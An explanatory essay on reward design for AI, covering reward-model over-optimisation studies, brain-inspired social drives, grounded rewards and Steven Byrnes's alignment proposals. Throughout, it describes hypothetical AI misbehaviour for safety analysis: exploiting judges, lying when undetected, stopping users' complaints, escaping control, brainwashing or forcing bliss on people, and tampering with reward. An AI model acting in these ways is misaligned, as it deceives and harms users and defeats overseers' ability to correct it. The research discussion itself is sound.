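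Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured such a decline in creative writing. They trained a large reference judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it chose correctly in about 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to match its choices, and used those to train models that write stories. They rated the writing models with Elo, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, which the reference judge decided. The model trained with one judge that reasoned before each choice reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this drop would mean the reference judge preferred stories from the model at its peak to the later ones about 85% of the time.

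The judge behind this decline had agreed with the reference judge on 83% of pairs of human-written stories. A judge of the same size that chose without reasoning was less accurate on those pairs, yet the model it trained reached a rating of 961. Accuracy on existing stories therefore did not reliably predict how well a judge would work in training. The reference judge is also a learned model and may misjudge machine-written stories, so these ratings don't show how much human readers would have noticed.

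In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Wang trained a small language model on school mathematics, using rewards from an AI judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 60% to 91%, while the share that matched the known correct answers fell from 33% to 11%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy ended at 32%. Wang doesn't count the decline under the AI judge as over-optimisation in the usual sense, because accuracy never improved before it fell. A stronger judge was harder to fool, but it still accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

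Developers can collect new comparisons as the system changes and retrain the reward model on all of them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this narrowed the gap between the reward model and a reference reward, though by less in later rounds. Using several reward models together also reduces over-optimisation but doesn't remove it, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

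### Would rewards from the brain do better?

Saturation would give some protection, because under drive reduction an agent's total discounted reward can never exceed its starting drive level, no matter what errors the agent exploits.

A developer can also cap a reward model. In the example with three answers, a cap of 0.54 would give the best and worst answers equal scores. Strong optimisation would then leave them in their original ratio of 49 to 2, and the average quality would rise to 0.88. A cap of 0.6 would still favour the worst answer, so the developer has to know roughly where the scores of good answers stop and errors begin. For hunger, a physiologist can look for that point in the body, but there is no obvious equivalent for a good story.

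A reward function inferred from the brain would also contain errors, because behaviour alone can't determine which reward function is correct. A capable system trained on it could exploit those errors as readily as a writing model exploits the errors of its judge.

Even a perfect copy of the brain's reward function would not be safe, because things like saccharin and heroin produce high reward without helping anyone survive or reproduce. People find such things by experiment and trade, and a system that searched harder would probably find more.

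The failures would often look different, though. A system that exploits an unbounded score has an incentive to keep producing more of whatever the score overrates, while one with a homeostatic reward might find a way to reset its need, as the puzzle-solving agents could, and then do nothing useful. Doing too little is usually less dangerous than never stopping, but not when the system's job is to monitor a patient.

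Researchers could compare drive-based reward with learned reward models in simulation. They could give a simulated animal a known drive, infer one reward function from its behaviour, and fit another to judges' comparisons of its actions. They could then train new agents on each reward function with increasing amounts of optimisation, and see which agents' performance, measured against the original drive, starts to decline first.

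### Learning rewards from what people do

A third option is to infer rewards from human behaviour rather than from people's judgements or innate drives. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that far more behavioural data exist than preference comparisons, because nobody has to label the behaviour. But small errors in what this method assumes about how people choose might cause large errors in the inferred reward.

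Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied it to altruism. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Each player made onion soup for points in 60-second rounds. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further. The player could help by leaving onions on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make their own soup. On average, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup and White players shared 0.14.

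The researchers extracted 2,958 sequences in which a player picked up an onion and put it somewhere, 476 of which ended at the bridge. For Latino and White players separately, they fitted a small neural network that turned features of the game, such as whether the other cook had an onion, into a reward. They adjusted the network until an agent trained on that reward visited the same situations as the players. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot was worth 1, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the one trained on White players.

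These weights don't measure how much each group cares about others. One weight is more than three times the other, although Latino players shared only 1.7 times as much as White players. Individual players varied far more than the group averages did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 onions per soup. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, so gender may explain part of the difference. The second cook also called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, but the model's features didn't include this. If some players shared because they found it hard to refuse a request, their behaviour would appear in the model as a liking for the other cook's success.

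Oliveira and colleagues then moved the rewards to a game about money, matching "has an onion" to "has money" by hand. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more often, as a higher weight on the other player's money should make it do. The researchers didn't have people play the money game, so they couldn't tell whether the agents donated as either group would.

The inferred reward is closer to a learned norm or a passing mood than to an innate drive. In the second round, players took the worse kitchen, and half were paired with a program that gave them onions. When the players who had received onions returned to the better kitchen, they shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. An innate wish to help wouldn't normally double within minutes, though being treated kindly might bring it out. Unlike most reward models, this one uses named features, so a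 user could notice that it gives no weight to requests for help.

### Several scores instead of one

Developers can also make a reward model easier to inspect by splitting its score. GLM-5's developers divide the quality of a general answer into correctness, emotional intelligence and performance on the particular task. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that makes teaching materials, scores a slide as

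0.6 × (rating from an AI judge) + 0.4 × (rating from layout rules)

with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. A handsome slide with overlapping text might get 5 from the judge and 1 from the rules, for a total of 3.4. A plainer slide with ratings of 3 and 4 would also get 3.4. The separate ratings show what is wrong with the first slide, but the total doesn't, and the system learns from the total.

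These weights stay the same whatever the system has just produced, unlike the weight an animal puts on water. A developer could give layout more weight after a run of untidy slides, but would still be choosing the components, whereas researchers who study drives have to discover which components exist.

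## Proposals to give AI systems human-like drives

Nobody has a complete reward function for any animal, but several researchers have proposed how AI developers might use one. Mineault and colleagues want to identify human reward functions, build the useful ones into AI systems, and leave out those behind aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They don't want a faithful copy, partly because two species that need the same things tend to compete for them. One useful drive might be caution in exploring, which would lead a system to avoid changing the world drastically even if it had misunderstood its instructions.

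Giving AI systems only the good human drives may not be possible, because the same drive can produce both good and bad behavior. In Steven Byrnes's theory, the desire for approval makes people follow norms but also flatter each other, so a designer who removed it to prevent sycophancy would lose the norm-following too. Removing a drive for power also wouldn't prevent power-seeking, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

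### Rewards from the environment

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) to take rewards from the world instead of the brain. They expect future AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience. They object to rewards from people who judge an action before seeing its effects, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on an action's effects, such as a cake's rating from someone who has eaten it instead of an expert's rating of the recipe. Their other examples include exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels.

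No single reward signal would suit a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward to improve those reports. Silver and Sutton hope a little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning and correct any misalignment.

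Suppose the network rewards a low resting heart rate, and the assistant recommends beta blockers, which slow the heart without improving fitness. If the user notices and complains, the network can give heart rate less weight. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* adds that agents might learn to recognise unintended consequences themselves, and that slow real-world trials, such as medical studies, would limit reckless progress.

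Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that correction works only until a system can plan around it. A system whose goal is a low heart rate has a reason to stop the user from complaining, and a capable planner would look for a way to do so. Before systems reached that point, developers would see their products improve and might conclude that their methods were safe.

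Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the reward would help. If the network can adjust 100 weights in the reward function, but every setting would make a powerful system dangerous, it is choosing from what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". His examples show signals that a system could exploit, but they don't prove that every combination is dangerous. User satisfaction is still not a safe standard for choosing the weights, because a system can also raise it by flattery or pressure. Byrnes accepts that rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger. That would sacrifice long-term planning, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

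### Reward function design as a field

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can transform what a system learns. For example, a program that earns −1 for winning the board game Reversi and +1 for losing becomes an expert at losing.

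Byrnes also collected several distinctions that he thinks the field needs, including one between reward functions that depend only on what an agent visibly does, which he calls "behaviourist", and those that also depend on what it is thinking. A behaviourist penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because an undetected lie looks the same as the truth. He expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. Human sympathy isn't behaviourist, since just believing that a friend is suffering can be painful.

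An agent can go wrong because its reward function is bad or because it learns the wrong lesson from a good one. The first problem is called specification gaming. The agent earns reward for something its designers didn't want, as when a program scored highly in a boat-racing game by driving in circles. The second is called goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes's example is someone who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain would reward taking it. Refusing is good for the person, but a designer might be alarmed by an agent that protects its learned values against its own reward function.

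Byrnes also separates desires about how things end up from desires about what happens on the way. An agent that wants people to be in control eventually could seize power now and return it later, but doing so would conflict with a desire for people to remain in control.

Finally, he considers when an agent's values should stop adapting to its reward. If they adapt for too long, the agent learns to exploit every error in the reward function, but if they stop too early, they may not apply properly to new situations. In his theory of sympathy, the brain avoids the first problem by learning what a person's presence is like only when someone is actually there.

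### Sympathy, approval and forced bliss

Byrnes's July 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* applies these ideas to a scenario in which someone has built a "brain-like AGI", an already powerful system that learns the way the human cortex does and pursues its reward with no concern for people. Other groups will probably build their own within a year or two, efforts to halt development have failed, and the programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to use. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the plan least likely to fail.

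Byrnes would give the system sympathy reward and approval reward, so that it wants people to be happy and to think well of it. He would omit the two hostile rewards, which make an enemy's suffering or anger rewarding. In his theory, programmers could do this by fixing the friend-or-enemy parameter at a positive value. The system could still oppose bullies, out of sympathy for their victims. A harder problem is that a system without any spite might misread spiteful people, because Byrnes thinks people recognise an emotion in others by briefly activating their own representation of it. He therefore allows that the system may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

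Sympathy reward alone would be dangerous, because a powerful system that only wanted people to feel good might restrain everyone and give them heroin, or replace humanity with whatever arrangement of matter felt the most pleasure. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) has a similar problem. It defines kindness as an intrinsic motivation to maximise another individual's reward, which the system would have to estimate. If this means the reward that the person's brain computes, giving them heroin would greatly increase it. If it means what the person would endorse, the system needs a description of human values that nobody has.

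Approval reward is meant to keep an AI from forcing bliss on people. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval develops into pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of other people's wishes. Someone proud of respecting others wouldn't drug them against their will, even if the others would enjoy it.

To build these drives, programmers would need the system to recognise what people feel. Byrnes leans towards letting it learn about emotions by watching videos, after which the programmers would find and label the concepts it has formed. Videos might be enough for a sympathy drive, but for an approval drive the system would also have to interact with people who react to it. The programmers could choose whose approval counts by having software recognise those people on video.

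### Whom the system would care about

A system with these drives might care about too few beings or too many. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would start with detectors for human faces and voices, which engineers already know how to build.

Testing the detectors would be fairly easy. But like people who look away from suffering, a system could reduce its own distress by no longer regarding some group as people, even if it still recognised their faces perfectly. Developers would therefore have to check that its concern persisted when caring caused it distress.

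A reader of the notes suggested that the system's concern for people might fade with geographical or ideological distance. If it fell with the square of distance, someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much. With the fourth power, they would count for a ten-thousandth, and the system would let 9,000 distant strangers suffer to spare one neighbour the same pain. Testing only whether the system cared about strangers at all would not reveal how steeply its concern fell.

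Byrnes would tune the system to care about people but not animals, reasoning that people generally want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them. This would leave animals unprotected wherever treating them well requires a large sacrifice.

### Honesty when nobody can catch a lie

Good conduct may also depend on a rough balance of power. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by lying and loses 20 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the average penalty is 2 points and the agent tells the truth, but at 1% the penalty averages only 0.2 points and the agent lies. A system far more intelligent than people could make the chance of getting caught negligible. It might also secure approval by manipulating people into adoring it. But an agent that loses 2 points from its own shame whenever it lies would stay honest whatever the chance of getting caught.

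Byrnes argues both sides of whether approval reward can produce such an agent. His own honesty seems at first to come from imagining the shame of getting caught. But he worries about getting caught even when the listener wouldn't mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them if he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest. He adds that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they could not manipulate into admiring them.

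These examples suggest that such motives exist, but not that they would last without a real audience. People with unchecked power often behave badly. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he thinks Lee stayed fairly humble during three decades in power in Singapore. This is one case, and Byrnes admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute.

The 2-point penalty for lying comes from a learned prediction of disapproval. If the system keeps learning, it may find that undetected lies never bring disapproval, and the penalty will shrink. If it stops learning, the penalty will last but may not apply to new kinds of deception. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continued learning, with the system using its foresight to protect the values it cares about. Since honesty could fade under continued learning, the plan relies on the system wanting to stay honest before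 it discovers that undetected lies bring no disapproval.

Researchers could study this in simulation by training agents to seek the approval of observers who catch a tenth of their lies, then gradually removing the observers. If the agents stayed honest only when the part of them that predicts disapproval had stopped learning, Byrnes's preferred option would look much worse.

### When good outcomes crowd out good conduct

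Even if the system takes pride in its conduct, its wish for people to be happy might be stronger. Byrnes answers that very strong sympathy would lead the system to force bliss on people and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overriding its other drives. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive.

| Plan | Pleasure | Respect for people's wishes |
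|---|---|---|
| Forced bliss | 100 | 0 |
| Leaving people alone | 0 | 100 |
| Help that people agree to | 60 | 60 |

Suppose the system adds the two scores, weighting pleasure by w and respect by 1 − w. It chooses the help that people agree to if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If this help scored only 40 on each, no weight would make the system choose it.

The right weight can also change. Suppose new technology makes both forced bliss and agreed help ten times as pleasurable. With w = 0.5, forced bliss now scores 500 and agreed help 330. Agreed help now wins only if w is between about 0.06 and 0.13. A weight that was safe in testing therefore becomes dangerous as the system grows more capable. An upper limit on pleasure, as in bounded objectives, would help. With a limit of 100 and w = 0.5, agreed help would score 80 and the other two plans 50 each.

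Byrnes also considers whether a system that respected social norms but wanted everyone in bliss might reach the same result slowly, by changing the norms until people accepted it. He replies that a system proud of respecting people would notice what it was doing and object. Human cultures drift because nobody is in charge, whereas a single dominant AI system could look ahead. But foresight would serve the system's desire for everyone to be in bliss as well as its pride in respecting people, and could help it find a series of steps that each seemed respectable. Byrnes no longer considers the problem unsolvable in principle, but he doesn't know what the right balance is.

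### A truth-seeking system

Byrnes tentatively favours a system that loves finding the truth and takes pride in sharing it. He describes two ways people come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts. Or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and take pride in being like them.

In the first route, programmers would choose a person, say Hugh, whose approval the system would be built to want. Hugh might approve of honest answers, but also of flattering ones, and seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes therefore prefers the second route, in which programmers would make confusion unpleasant and understanding rewarding, hoping the system would come to take pride in honesty and insight, as Byrnes believes he did.

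The system would have read-only access to books and websites. It would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people, even when they didn't like its conclusions. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail. People might ignore correct advice, or the system might care so much about the future that it escaped and acted on its own. He thinks the alternatives are worse. An assistant that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. A system that acted independently from the start would need even better values, because it would decide the future itself.

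The weakest step is from curiosity to honesty. Byrnes acknowledges that a dislike of confusion isn't enough to make a system safe, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs. A fraudster can also enjoy solving puzzles. Byrnes can't yet fully explain how enjoying something privately turns into pride in sharing it. He once attributed this to people mistakenly assuming that others share their tastes, but an intelligent system would soon correct that mistake, and he now suspects a different mechanism.

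He plans to study research on human personality next, which could test his idea. If he is right, people who strongly dislike confusion should be unusually honest even when they gain nothing by it. He also admits that the design appeals to him partly because it resembles his own temperament.

A reader of the notes suggested making AI systems averse to risk instead, drawing on a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such a system would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied that the same preference would discourage honest advice. The system would choose a plan that sounded good and was sure to earn it $500 over an unwelcome plan that might work but could earn it nothing. The reader answered that people could let the system act without approving each plan. Byrnes thinks this would amount to releasing it. They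 mainly disagree about whether a risk-averse system would still cooperate once nobody could stop it.

### The same drives in a different life

Drives produce human values only together with a body and an upbringing, and an AI system would have neither in the usual sense. Byrnes accepts that the same drives might lead to different behaviour in a system that lacks a human body and culture and learns at a different speed. But he cites evidence that innate drives have fairly predictable effects on adult personality despite differences in upbringing, except in extreme cases such as feral children. Mineault and colleagues are less confident, because even identical twins can lead very different lives.

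Family studies can't settle how much upbringing would shape the values of an AI system with human-like drives. The children in these studies all had human bodies and grew up among people, whereas an AI system's upbringing would differ from theirs far more than one family's differs from another's. To find out, developers would have to raise many copies of a system in different simulated surroundings and see which values were consistent across the copies.

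### Cruelty without hatred

Human drives have also led to war and persecution. Byrnes replies that programmers could adjust the strength of each drive, which nobody can do with a child. He adds that some intelligent and ambitious people have good values, so a suitable reward function probably exists. A reader of his notes doubted that the friendly and hostile drives could be separated, because the same processes are likely to produce both.

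Even if hostility can be separated from the other drives, removing it wouldn't remove cruelty. People take revenge out of sympathy for a victim, and they join in persecution to win their friends' approval. Byrnes compares indifferent AI systems to the Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans and took their land. But those Europeans presumably had the drives for sympathy and approval that he wants to install, so the example also counts against his plan, unless the AI system would care about outsiders more reliably than those Europeans did.

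### Whether any reward can withstand strong optimisation

Some critics think that no reward function, however human-like, would be safe if a powerful system optimised it hard enough. One reader of Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would seize control of the reward signal itself rather than pursue the things that bring reward.

Byrnes disagrees. Suppose an agent earns reward when someone presses a button, and it has come to value the button being pressed. It may know that it could get the same reward by cutting into the wall and connecting two wires. But it judges this plan by its present values, and the plan doesn't get the button pressed. Similarly, people can understand how cocaine works without wanting to take it.

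This explains why an agent might never start tampering with its reward, but Byrnes agrees that a single try could change its values. An agent that learns by trial and error might tamper with its reward by accident. The design's safety would then depend on preventing such accidents, which a good reward function can't do alone.

Social rewards might offer some protection. Another reader asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes suggested that admiration is less exciting when it comes from someone who would admire you whatever you did. If a designer copied approval reward without this feature, the resulting AI systems might do little except praise one another.

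### What would carry over to language models

Byrnes's proposals are for agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning, but leading AI systems begin as language models. These first learn to predict human text, so they pick up human ways of responding without needing a drive to imitate anyone. For this reason, Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the apparent kindness of language models was evidence in their favour, though with caveats. He also thought that reinforcement learning was already making some models behave worse. If he is right, his proposals will become more relevant to language models as developers rely more on that kind of training.

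Detectors for faces and voices would matter little to a system that mostly reads and writes. The difference between punishing lies and punishing detected lies applies directly to language models, because a reward model can penalise only the lies it recognises. Developers also face a version of Byrnes's dilemma about when learning should stop. Without retraining, a reward model becomes easier to exploit as the language model changes, but continued retraining can introduce new errors from its judges.

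A reward that depends on what the system is thinking may be the most useful idea to borrow from the brain. The brain has to connect innate circuits to unlabelled concepts. Researchers have an easier task with a language model, because they can give it examples of honest and deceptive text and look for activity that distinguishes the two. They could then penalise the activity linked to deception, even when a judge would have believed the lie. But the model might learn to represent its lies differently instead of lying less.

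Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by training one copy of a model with an ordinary judge and another with an added penalty for internal signs of deception. They would then ask both copies questions whose answers the researchers knew but the judge could not check. If the second copy lied less, the penalty would have made it more honest. If it lied as often but showed fewer signs of deception, training would only have taught it to hide its lies from the detector.
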